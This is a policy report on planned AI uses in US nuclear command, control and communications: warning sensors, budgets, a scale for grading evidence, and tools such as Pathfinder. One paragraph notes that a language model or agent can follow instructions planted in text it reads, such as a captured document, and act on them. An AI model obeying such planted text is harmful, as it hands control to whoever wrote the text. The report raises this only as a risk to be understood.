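# Planned uses of artificial intelligence in the modernization of US nuclear command, control and communications

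## What the nuclear command system does and why it is being rebuilt

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, command posts and communication links the United States would use to detect a nuclear attack, bring a decision to the president and send the president's order to its nuclear forces. Those forces are bombers, submarines with ballistic missiles, and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, cites an estimate that NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread across several military services and commands. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, oversees NC3 from Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska.

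The Department of Defense, which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025, is replacing many of these systems. Its officials and planning documents describe five uses for artificial intelligence in the replacements: processing sensor data, preparing options for leaders, routing messages, defending networks and predicting equipment failures. The benefits and harms an AI tool could bring depend a good deal on where in the system it is used.

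### The five functions

The current official description of NC3 comes from the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of nuclear weapons policy that administrations issue from time to time. It is likely to stay current for a while, since Pentagon officials testified in March 2026 that they would not conduct a new formal review. It divides the work into five functions:

- Detection, warning and attack characterization: noticing a launch, telling leaders about it, and working out what is coming and where it will land.
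- Adaptive nuclear planning: building or changing strike options during a crisis, as opposed to choosing among plans that staff prepared years earlier.
- Conferencing: connecting the president with advisers and commanders so that the president can decide.
- Receipt and execution of the president's orders by the forces.
- Management and direction of those forces, before and after any order.

An older Pentagon list, from a 2020 handbook, divides the same work differently. According to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, it begins with monitoring friendly and foreign forces in general and explicitly includes training and maintenance under force management. Software that predicts equipment failures therefore fits more clearly into the older list than the newer one. Cortino and Murphy also expect the divisions to blur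 in a real crisis, when leaders and operators are short of time and have conflicting reports.

### From a launch to an order

When a missile is launched from a silo on another continent, the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect the heat of its motor within minutes. That signal fades when the motor burns out and the missile coasts through space. Large ground radars then detect the missile and track it. The Space Force operates such radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

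The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines sensor reports to judge whether North America, or US forces or allies elsewhere, are under attack. It relies on what the military calls dual phenomenology, which requires evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. A fault or natural phenomenon that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other. This requirement delays confirmation, because the radar cannot detect a missile until it comes into view. The delay matters because an ICBM can travel between continents in under thirty minutes.

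The assessment goes to the command centers. The main one is the National Military Command Center inside the Pentagon; STRATCOM has its own Global Operations Center in Nebraska. If an attack destroys the centers on the ground, the president and the defense secretary can work from an E-4B, a Boeing 747 the Air Force has fitted out as a flying command post. In the conference that follows the assessment, the president hears what the sensors show and what options STRATCOM provides. Only the president has the authority to make the decision.

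If the president orders a strike, the order becomes an emergency action message, a short encoded text with authentication codes that prove its origin. Command centers send it over several routes at once, including land lines, undersea cables, special terminals at the command posts, and the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which are hardened to keep working in a nuclear war. The E-6B Mercury, a modified Boeing 707, also relays orders to submarines at sea.

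In an underground launch control center, a missile crew receives the message, decodes it, checks the codes and carries out the order if they match. A crew aboard the E-6B can also launch the ICBMs from the air. Throughout, commanders need to know which forces still exist and are ready, and they need a working link to tell those forces to stop. The Pentagon's definition of NC3 covers ending nuclear operations as well as starting them.

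### Always and never

Cortino and Murphy describe the standard for the nuclear command system as "always/never". When the president orders a launch, the forces must always be able to carry it out, whatever the conditions. And no nuclear weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. Many measures that serve one of these demands work against the other.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an order can travel over four independent links, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that at least one link delivers the order is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single link. The extra links therefore help with "always". But if each link also has a one in 10,000 chance of delivering a forged order that a crew would accept, four links raise that risk to about four in 10,000, which is worse for "never". Requiring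 two links to deliver the same message has the opposite effect. In a system with only two links, this rule reduces the risk of a forgery to one in 100 million, but a genuine order gets through only 25 percent of the time.

Authentication codes ease the conflict, since a crew that can check a message for itself need not trust the link that carried it. But they don't remove it. A program that screens incoming traffic and holds back anything suspicious will stop some forgeries, but it may eventually hold back a real order. A program that automatically routes messages around a destroyed relay will deliver more real orders, but it needs the power to reconfigure the network, and an intruder who takes over the program gets that power too. The 94 percent figure also assumes that the four links fail independently. If they all run the same software, one flaw can disable them together, and the figure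 no longer holds.

The rule does not cover one serious failure: a president ordering a launch because of a mistaken warning. The order would still be valid, and forces that carried it out would satisfy both "always" and "never". Only the warning function and the people who question its output guard against such a launch.

### What the Pentagon is replacing

Much of this equipment is old. Cortino and Murphy date the last significant upgrade to the 1980s, when the Reagan administration added mobile command posts and better protection against electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can burn out electronics. After the Cold War, attention moved to counterterrorism, and the services put off replacements or added pieces one at a time. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis 2026), the general who commands the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs says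 the president relies on Cold War-era architecture. The Air Force has only four E-4Bs, and his chief worry about the fleet is keeping enough of them fit to fly. The Air Force has turned to a retired NASA 747 for spare parts.

The system is being rebuilt partly because it is old and partly because the threats to it have changed. The Nuclear Posture Review calls for better protection against cyberattack, attacks on satellites and electromagnetic pulse. The same passage calls for "advanced decision support technology", a phrase that could include AI but does not name it.

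Much of the work involves replacing analog equipment with digital. Under the Sentinel program, which is to replace the Minuteman III ICBM, the Air Force plans to refit 450 silos and 45 launch control centers with new command and communications equipment and lay fiber-optic cable between them. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) thought the planned start date of May 2029 unlikely, and cited officials who expect the changeover to take 15 years or more, with some Minuteman missiles in service as late as 2050. During that time, old and new equipment will have to work together, and any software that draws on both will have to be compatible with each. Davis describes two other projects, an upgrade that merges older mission-planning programs into a single tool that staff can share in real time, and a digital network, still in development, that does not depend on satellites.

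Digital equipment matters for AI because software can analyze and learn from sensor readings, message traffic and fault logs only when they exist in digital form. The switch to digital equipment also gives an intruder more to attack. Cortino and Murphy also question whether the internet-like networks now entering NC3 have been shown to work under all the kinds of damage that a war could cause.

Three services are buying the main replacements. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) lists the amounts the administration has requested from Congress for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

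| Job | In service now | Replacement | Buyer | Schedule | Fiscal 2027 request (year before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning from space | SBIRS | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) | Space Force | First launch slipped to 2026 | $1.5 billion ($1.4 billion) |
| Protected satellite links | AEHF | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | Space Force | In development | $2.0 billion ($1.1 billion) |
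| Flying command post for the president | E-4B | E-4C | Air Force | Mid to late 2030s | $2.2 billion ($1.8 billion) |
| Relay to submarines | E-6B | E-130J | Navy | From the late 2020s; E-6B can serve until 2038 | $1.9 billion ($1.2 billion) |
| Launching ICBMs from the air | E-6B | "Looking Glass-Next" | Air Force | Early planning | No separate figure |

These plans keep changing. Albon (2025), in *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, reported another delay to the warning satellites, which were already behind schedule. In May 2026, Cortino and Murphy still listed two additional satellites to watch the northern regions from polar orbit, with a launch in 2028. According to Liang, the new budget request contains no money for them; the $1.5 billion is for two satellites in geosynchronous orbit, high above the equator. The table includes its last row because the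 Navy's new aircraft will take over only one of the E-6B's two jobs. For the other, the Air Force had only announced a meeting with possible contractors as of December 2025.

Responsibility for NC3, like its equipment, was long scattered. In 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made the head of STRATCOM the single operational commander for NC3. A second *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service explains that STRATCOM sets the requirements, but the Air Force, Navy and Space Force still hold most of the money and run the programs. To coordinate these programs, General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until late 2025, drew up an NC3 roadmap, a plan for developing the system's technology. At the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) hearing on Admiral Richard Correll's nomination to succeed Cotton, the senator who opened the hearing said the next commander would have to continue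 that work. If there is a delivery schedule for AI tools in NC3, it is most likely in the roadmap.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that NC3 and early warning would cost $154 billion over 2025–2034, 32 percent more than it had estimated two years before. About half of that, $78 billion, is for early warning. Split by purpose, $79 billion of the total is for modernization and the rest is for keeping systems running. The estimate assumes that every program stays on budget, though the office notes that defense programs often exceed their budgets.

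The yearly figures have also risen. The Congressional Budget Office counted $14.1 billion for 2025, and the Department of War requested $20.2 billion for NC3 in fiscal 2027, though the two may not count exactly the same systems. The department's *FY2027 Budget Request* lists $71.4 billion for the whole nuclear enterprise, which seems to include the $20.2 billion. In *War Department's $1.5 trillion budget proposal includes sizable nuclear triad investments*, Lopez reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described $71 billion as covering both the weapons and NC3 in his testimony. The four programs priced in the table total $7.6 billion, so even if all of them count toward the $20.2 billion, most of the money goes to less conspicuous items.

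### Three kinds of software

When officials say that AI will support part of NC3, they may mean programs that work, and fail, in very different ways. Some of what people now call AI is close to what NC3 has had for decades. In the late 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), one of the first computer networks, linked early warning systems to the centers that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of radars that the Air Force completed in 1961, extended computer-aided warning from bombers to missiles.

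Programs of that generation follow fixed rules written by engineers. For example, a program might alert the operators if an infrared sensor and a radar report the same object and its projected path ends in North America. Anyone with access to the code can trace why the program did what it did, and testers can try each branch. The weakness of such a program is that it will apply its rules even to cases nobody thought of.

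Machine learning replaces the handwritten rule with one that a computer derives from examples. To build a launch detector, developers collect many infrared recordings, label each one as a missile or something else, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The finished detector does only that task. It gives each new recording a score, say 0.97 for "missile", and people choose the score at which an alarm goes off. Lowering that threshold means fewer missed launches but more false alarms. Such a program can beat any handwritten rule on recordings that resemble its training data, but on unfamiliar ones it may be wrong and still return a high score. This is a drawback for launch detection because no one has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to use test flights, space launches and simulations. Network defense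 is an easier place to start, since ordinary traffic supplies examples every day. Davis mentions using machine learning there to spot intrusions and attempts to overload a network.

General-purpose language models are the newest kind of AI. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions. One model can summarize intelligence reports, draft a plan, compare two options and write computer code without being built specifically for any of those tasks. An agent is such a model with access to other software and permission to use it. The model selects an action, uses the result to select the next one, and continues until its output marks the task as complete.

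That breadth makes these models attractive to a staff short of time, but also hard to certify. Testers can measure a launch detector against a few thousand labeled recordings, but no comparable collection exists for everything a planner might ask. A model's answer can change with the wording of the question, and its false statements are as fluent as its true ones, so readers can't tell them apart by style. The model can also follow instructions contained in text it reads, such as a captured document, as if they came from its user. If the model only writes summaries, a person may catch such errors when reading them, but an agent can act on them before anyone does.

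## How to tell a working system from a plan

Officials tend to describe AI in NC3 in the same few words whether they mean software that operators use every day, a project under contract, or an idea they hope someone will take up. "We are integrating AI" could describe any of the three. A four-grade scale helps to distinguish them. It ranks each claim by the best public document that supports it, regardless of how confident the speaker sounds.

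### Four grades of evidence

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Typical document |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested | Someone who knows the field thinks AI could or will do the job | Speech, panel remark, strategy paper |
| Said to be in development | A responsible official states that work on a particular tool is under way | Testimony to Congress |
| Funded or solicited | The government has requested money for the tool or invited companies to build it | Budget line, contract notice |
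| Fielded | Operators use the tool in their regular work | Operational test report, official statement of use |

Each grade applies to one tool doing one job. If STRATCOM's staff used a language model to summarize news reports, that would be a fielded use of AI at a nuclear command, but it would not show whether AI helps detect missiles.

Much of what officials and experts say in public belongs in the lowest grade. At an Air & Space Forces Association panel in March 2025, for example, speakers discussed AI for routing messages, defending networks and maintaining equipment. Such panels help show what people in the field want, but panelists do not have to name a program or give a schedule, and any who work for contractors may hope to sell what they describe.

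Testimony ranks higher because officials have to answer for it, often to the same senators a year later. Which official is testifying also matters. NC3 is one of six responsibilities that Correll listed in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, his written answers to the Senate as the nominee to lead STRATCOM. The commander can therefore say with authority whether operators use a tool, but the people who run the purchasing programs know more about how far along it is. Similarly, when Senator Joni Ernst asked Correll, by then the commander, which modernization programs had the worst cost growth and delays, he replied that the managers in charge of them were the experts. The exchange is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026).

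A budget line or a contract notice shows that a plan has gone beyond talk, though perhaps not far. The president's budget is only a request, which Congress can cut. Programs can also be dropped from the request, as the two polar warning satellites were for fiscal 2027. A notice that requests information from companies or invites them to a meeting commits the government to nothing. The Air Force's meeting about a new aircraft for launching ICBMs would therefore fall short of the third grade, while a notice inviting bids for a specified product would reach it.

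The best evidence for the top grade, "fielded," is a report on an operational test, in which ordinary crews use the equipment under realistic conditions. A demonstration by the developer's own engineers is not enough. An official statement that crews use the tool also qualifies, even if it doesn't include an error rate, because "fielded" means that a tool is in use, whether or not it works well.

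### How official wording changed

The term "artificial intelligence" entered official descriptions of NC3 gradually. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) proposed using new technologies to display information and analyze data in support of the president's decisions, but did not mention AI there. The 2022 review used the phrase "advanced decision support technology", which was no more specific.

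STRATCOM's commander sends Congress a written posture statement each year on the command's forces, needs and plans. In the NC3 section of the February 2024 statement, Cotton (2024) described satellites, aircraft, message systems and conferencing equipment in some detail. The closest he came to mentioning AI was a remark that working with industry and universities was vital for "safely integrating new technologies" into NC3.

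Thirteen months later, Cotton's March 2025 statement included AI in a subheading, next to cybersecurity. He wrote that STRATCOM "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning). He also called for network defense to use AI and advanced data analysis, tailored to the systems concerned, so that operators would understand a situation better and respond in time.

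He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, and pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. That pledge repeats a sentence from the 2022 review, so the safeguard was in official policy before STRATCOM began to say, in its statements on NC3, that it would use AI.

The change between 2024 and 2025 is good evidence that STRATCOM wanted Congress to know of its interest in AI, but weak evidence of what engineers had built. "Data analysis" in 2018 could already have included machine learning. The new subheading may only mean that the command's staff had begun to use the common name for work already under way, or that they had been asked about AI often enough to want a standard answer.

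Correll took over as commander in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and gave the next year's testimony to the Senate committee on March 26, 2026. In his spoken opening statement, he listed five areas in which threats were changing: cyberattack, weapons against satellites, competition for the radio spectrum, new kinds of missiles, and supply chains. He did not list AI, although he mentioned "rapid technological change".

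Senator Deb Fischer then asked him about opportunities to strengthen NC3 modernization. Correll said the work was on a good trajectory. He described an analytic model that STRATCOM had developed to help the Pentagon choose future investments in light of those five threats, and he singled out cybersecurity. He did not describe the model's method or say whether it used AI. Its purpose was to guide spending decisions, not to handle warnings or orders.

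Fischer then asked whether STRATCOM could use new technology from private companies. Correll pointed to REACH, a facility associated with the University of Nebraska, through which the command looks at smaller companies' technology for NC3 and for operations in the radio spectrum. An AI product could enter NC3 that way, but Correll did not name one.

Later, answering Senator Jeanne Shaheen, he said the command needed to be able to detect when a sophisticated intruder was changing a network's traffic patterns, and then send the right experts to deal with it. He did not mention machine learning, though it is an obvious candidate for the detection. Others at the hearing mentioned AI in different contexts. General Stephen Whiting of US Space Command spoke of companies that want to put AI data centers in orbit, and Senator Jacky Rosen mentioned AI in the design of nuclear weapons.

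Correll has talked about AI more readily in speeches. Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that, in his opening remarks at STRATCOM's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll said the Pentagon was replacing all three parts of the nuclear force, modernizing NC3, fielding advanced conventional weapons, and integrating AI and autonomous systems, all at the same time. NC3 and AI are separate items in Salem's account, so the remarks do not show that AI is going into NC3. It could be going almost anywhere in the armed forces.

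GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* covers another speech by Correll, at DODIIS Worldwide, a conference on information systems for military intelligence. He described AI as one of several technologies that are reshaping the threats the United States faces. That claim concerns the strategic environment, including what adversaries may do with AI, so it does not qualify for even the lowest grade as evidence of AI in American NC3. The audience probably has some influence on how much a commander says about AI. U.S. Strategic Command also lists a keynote address at the conference's 2024 meeting, where people who build and run information systems would expect to hear about AI.

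### What stays secret

Outsiders have to judge whether a system is working or only planned without seeing the most informative documents. War plans are secret because an opponent who knew them could move or protect the targets, or strike the forces assigned to attack them. A planning tool trained or tested on real plans would be secret for the same reason, and so would most of its output.

The weaknesses of NC3 are secret because an opponent could exploit them. With machine learning, this secrecy extends even to routine performance figures. If a program that screens network traffic misses one of five kinds of intrusion, an intruder who learned which kind would know what to try. Someone who knew the score at which a launch detector raises an alarm could try to keep a real launch below it or produce a false reading above it. A commercial developer might publish error rates to win customers,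 but the developer of an NC3 tool has good reason to keep them from almost everyone.

Congress receives more information than the public does. At the March 2025 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2025), Fischer said she looked forward to hearing in the closed session how Cotton planned to reduce the risks from delays to new weapons. In 2026 Correll told senators that the command and control system for Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense, would be part of a technology demonstration that summer, then offered to say more in a classified setting. An open hearing can show that a project exists but leave out nearly all the information needed to judge it.

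Public budgets and audits also leave out details. Some defense spending is described only in classified annexes, which cleared members of Congress and their staff can read. The public budget may list such a program as a sum without a description, or may not list it separately at all. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, sometimes writes a full restricted report and a shorter public one that omits what the Pentagon considers sensitive. A reader of the public version may learn that the auditors recommended better testing, but not which test the system failed.

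An AI tool's absence from the public inventories of federal AI uses is no evidence of whether NC3 uses it. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, told federal agencies to make these inventories and share them with the public where possible, but it exempts AI in defense and national security systems. Federal law defines national security systems to include those involving command and control of military forces, which plainly covers NC3. The White House budget office's April 2025 instructions also excuse the Department of Defense from listing its individual uses. An AI tool could therefore run in NC3 for years without appearing in the inventories.

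Secrecy also affects which evidence reaches the public. Commanders have reason to speak openly about modernization and new technology, because nuclear deterrence depends on opponents believing that the system works and because they need Congress to pay for it. They have much less reason to announce that a tool performed badly in a test, or that the staff tried it and went back to the old method. The public record therefore probably overrepresents plans relative to failures, although it is hard to know by how much.

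### What the budget can show

Budget documents are among the best public sources for moving a claim above the second grade. Each year the Pentagon publishes justification books alongside its budget request to Congress. For a research program, these usually describe the purpose, the work done so far, the work planned and the cost of each part. An entry requesting money for machine-learning software in a warning system would be strong evidence that the project was real. Readers could then check the following year's books to see whether the project was still listed and funded.

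The budget totals are much less useful, because neither the overall NC3 request for fiscal 2027 nor the sums for the main satellite and aircraft programs show how much, if any, of the money is for AI. Judged on these figures alone, no AI tool in NC3 reaches the third grade.

Budgets may not show all the money spent on AI for NC3. A contractor building a ground station for the warning satellites could write machine-learning software as part of the larger job, and the budget would show only the ground station. NC3 spending is also spread across the budgets of several services, and a tool that serves both nuclear and conventional forces might not be labeled NC3 in any of them. Program offices also know that AI attracts attention, and a description that mentions it may refer to a small feature of a project that is mostly cables and servers. A budget entry is useful if it ties an amount of money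 to a described piece of AI software with a job in NC3.

Requirements come before budgets, and they too can make a project seem further along than it is. Cotton reported in 2025 that STRATCOM had published three Initial Capabilities Documents for NC3 in the past year and expected to publish six more during fiscal 2025. Such a document describes something the forces need to do but cannot yet do well enough. Cotton described the subjects as interoperability, adaptability and reliable command and control under all conditions. AI might help with any of these, but so might other improvements, such as better radios. He also mentioned prototypes, demonstrations and experiments with emerging technologies, again without connecting any of them to AI.

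### Two opposite mistakes

Silence about AI does not prove that no plan or system exists. In his spoken opening to Congress in 2025, STRATCOM's commander, Cotton, asked for the urgent modernization of nuclear weapons and NC3 and did not mention AI, but his written statement for the same hearing had AI in a subheading. The transcript marks where the written statement belongs but doesn't include the text. Someone who searched only the spoken opening would have wrongly concluded that Cotton had nothing to tell Congress about AI that day. Correll also submitted a written statement in 2026, so what he left out of his spoken remarks cannot settle what STRATCOM was planning.

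The other mistake is to take a speech as proof that a system exists. Correll said at the Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon is integrating AI. That can be true without any AI having been installed in NC3.

How much either kind of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would be if the tool existed, and how likely if it did not. A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that operators already use a certain AI tool for nuclear planning. Such a tool would be highly classified, so even if it exists, the chance that any public document mentions it may be only 20 percent. The analyst searches and finds nothing. If the tool does not exist, finding nothing is certain; if it does, finding nothing still has an 80 percent chance. The revised probability is

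(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.26,

or 26 percent. The search has barely changed anything.

Now suppose the tool predicts when ordinary generators at a radar site will need repair. Its maker would want to advertise it, and the contract would probably be public, so the chance of a public mention might be 90 percent. Starting again from 30 percent, an empty search lowers the probability to about 4 percent. The empty search is much stronger evidence here because there was less reason to keep the tool secret.

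The same calculation works for speeches. If a commander would speak warmly about AI with 80 percent probability when a tool is in use and 60 percent probability when it isn't, hearing the speech raises the analyst's estimate that the tool is in use from 30 percent to about 36 percent. A speech is stronger evidence only if it includes something a commander would be unlikely to say if the tool did not exist, such as its name, the unit that uses it or the date it went into service.

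These percentages are guesses, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones. Still, the comparison gives a reason to search hardest for evidence on maintenance and other less secret uses, where finding nothing would be informative. For war planning, the public evidence will often support only a low grade, and the truth could be quite different.

### Grading one claim

Cotton's 2025 sentence that STRATCOM will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" is probably the most important public claim on the subject up to that point. It came from the commander responsible for NC3, in a formal statement to Congress. But "decision-making" could refer to the president choosing whether to retaliate, a planner choosing aircraft for a mission, or a technician choosing to disconnect a computer that may have been compromised. These would need different software, and a mistake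 would have very different consequences. Since the sentence appears under a heading on cybersecurity and AI, the technician's case is at least as plausible as the president's.

The verb is in the future tense, and the sentences after it suggest that much of the work lay ahead. Cotton wrote that STRATCOM required data scientists with AI expertise who could work at several levels of classification. He also saw opportunities to use digital engineering, the design and testing of systems with shared computer models, to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". It would be odd to mention such a gap if AI were already well established there, so this is some evidence against wide use in March 2025, though it doesn't rule out a few tools in particular offices.

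On the same page, Cotton names one project, the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which Congress directed and STRATCOM leads. Instrumentation here means equipment and software that record activity on a network so that defenders can notice an intrusion. According to Cotton, the pilot is meant to work with any hardware and with other analytic tools in NC3, and to suit the needs of each site and platform. That is enough to grade the pilot as "said to be in development", but not to establish whether it contains AI. Cotton called for AI in the paragraph before he introduced the pilot, but his description of the pilot includes no AI component. The pilot might collect the data that a machine-learning program would need and leave the analysis to other software or to people.

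Cotton's claim about decision-making therefore gets the lowest grade, "suggested", despite his rank. He named no tool that would speed up decisions, no developer, no sum of money and no unit using it. If a later justification book requested money for machine-learning software in the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, that software would move up to "funded". The broader claim would stay at "suggested" until someone in authority said which decisions AI was supposed to speed up and which tools it would use.

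## Processing sensor data for missile warning

US missile-warning sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches worldwide in 2025, Whiting (2026) told the Senate in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*. None was a nuclear attack. Warning crews spend nearly all their time ruling out such launches as threats, and officials hope AI will help them do this faster without ever dismissing a real attack.

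### How crews check a warning now

Six SBIRS satellites watch for missile launches, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). A missile's motor appears as a bright point in their infrared data, and software on the ground compares the point's brightness and motion with stored patterns for known types of missile. It then estimates the launch site, the likely type and the general direction. It cannot yet predict the warhead's impact point precisely, because a small difference in speed when the motor stops shifts that point by many kilometers.

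Radar provides precise measurements, timing the echoes of its radio pulses to find an object's distance. A coasting missile follows a path set almost entirely by gravity, so a short series of measurements is enough to calculate where it will land. The software also checks whether the radar track matches the path predicted from the infrared track. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes today's warning software as a rule-based system that identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators to validate. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, assesses whether an attack is under way and informs both governments.

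Natural phenomena have caused false alarms in both radar and infrared warning systems. In October 1960 the new warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computer reported missiles. In September 1983 Soviet infrared satellites reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The moon does not produce a short, hot plume, and a bright cloud does not produce a radar track that climbs out of the atmosphere, so checking one kind of sensor against the other, as the dual phenomenology rule requires, should expose either error. Two infrared satellites looking from similar angles might both have made the same mistake.

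Operators can add context that the sensors cannot measure, such as equipment trouble at a site, another country's announcement of a space launch, or tense relations. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, doubted the alarm partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may detect launches well but lack this political and military context.

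New weapons are making the radar half of the check less dependable. In *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026), NORAD's commander says Russia intends its Sarmat missile to be able to approach from the south on a partial orbit, in the hope of evading the older warning radars. Whiting describes a similar Chinese project. Gliding warheads leave the ballistic path and maneuver, so a calculation based on gravity gives the wrong landing point. Guillot also says that China has begun to field a conventionally armed ICBM that could reach Alaska, so even a correct report of an incoming ICBM no longer proves that the attack is nuclear.

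### What officials want from AI

As director of the NC3 Enterprise Center, the STRATCOM office that coordinates the whole system, Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz told Inside Defense that the center aimed to use machine learning to move information more efficiently among decision-makers, forces and weapon systems. Her "perfect example" started with data from "many different sensor systems". She described AI as a kind of information technology and said algorithms would not make decisions or carry out the nuclear mission. The interview is undated, so it is unclear whether this aim came before or after STRATCOM began telling Congress about AI.

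Cotton made a related argument, saying that AI could work through vast streams of surveillance data and give commanders a single picture far faster than older methods, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. His argument reflects a complaint that the military collects more data than it can use. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, complained of data "left on the cutting room floor" in Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021).

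The complaint probably applies less to missile launches than to other kinds of surveillance. A burning rocket motor is easy to detect, and software already examines the data within seconds or minutes. The neglected data are more likely to concern faint objects, such as cruise missiles, or slow preparations, such as mobile launchers leaving their bases. If so, AI could do more to give leaders earlier notice of a threat than to speed up launch reports.

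Saltini and colleagues expect AI fusion software, which combines data from several sensors, to reduce false alarms, confirm threats sooner and help tell warheads from decoys. They base this on STRATCOM's priorities and on hints in official documents, not on a particular program. Whiting told the Senate that Space Command had strengthened its data fusion and machine learning over the previous year, but he did not name a specific tool.

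### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, which NORAD was using by early 2021, is the nearest known working example. It could combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and civilian government sensors into one picture. Before that, VanHerck said, staff at NORAD's regional sectors passed data to one another by telephone. Janes' *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* explains that Pathfinder takes in raw radar data, fuses it and applies machine learning. Raw data matter because a radar normally discards many weak or odd echoes as clutter before an operator sees them, and a few of those echoes are real aircraft.

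In 2015 a small gyrocopter flew through restricted airspace and landed in central Washington, and no single system detected it. NORAD later ran that day's recordings through Pathfinder, and the aircraft was easy to find. This is decent evidence that fusion can recover a target that separate systems discarded. But the people running the test knew the gyrocopter was there. They would also need to know how many birds, weather echoes and private planes the software flags on an ordinary day, which VanHerck did not say.

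The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, worked with NORAD on Pathfinder. Its director at the time, Mike Brown, said operators have about 12 minutes to decide what to do about an apparent attack through North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had cut minutes off the time they needed.

Pathfinder is only partly a use of AI in nuclear command, although Mishra and Reiner count it as one. The project is also called Air Threat Response, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A better picture of the air helps with nuclear warning because bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear weapons. Janes describes a broader plan that also covered land, sea, space and cyberspace. But the successes officials have described in public involve finding a gyrocopter and drones, which is a different task from deciding whether an infrared flash is an ICBM.

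Pathfinder's present status is unclear. The Air Force's five-year contract with the software company Kinetica, worth up to $100 million, began in early 2021. Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification* reports that US Central Command used the algorithms to identify drones while Guillot was its deputy commander. Guillot later led both NORAD and US Northern Command, which share a headquarters. In August 2024 he said Northern Command was moving to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that fuses satellite images, location data and intercepted communications, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. His March 2026 statement to the Senate mentions neither Pathfinder nor AI.

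Forecast International's *NORAD's Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026) reports a new Air Force request of $39.2 million for fiscal 2027 to support similar experiments at the two commands. The planned work includes "AI driven dashboards" that combine sensor feeds with logistics and mission plans, and the budget text gives border monitoring and detecting trafficking as examples. Maven or these dashboards may have absorbed Pathfinder, but none of these accounts establishes that.

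### New ground systems and missile defense

The Space Force is also replacing the software that processes data from the warning satellites. The new ground system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), will serve both SBIRS and its successors. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders describes the aim as gathering data from old and new satellites and from ground sensors, fusing it, and getting it to users quickly.

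On September 23, 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operations. Space Operations Command said the software improved speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack. Conventional software could produce all of those gains, so the upgrade is not evidence that the warning system uses machine learning. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, awarded the company SciTec $259 million in April 2025 for further processing software. Officials expect FORGE's command-and-control component to be fully working in 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025).

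The most specific public report of machine learning for processing missile-warning data comes from Agahi, who writes that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses characteristics such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

Officials are more open about AI in missile defense. Space Systems Command says that tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to deal with fast, maneuvering weapons, and it has made 20 agreements with 12 companies for space-based interceptors. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) mentions two company partnerships for such work, one between Northrop and the AI firm Camgian and the other between BAE and Scale AI.

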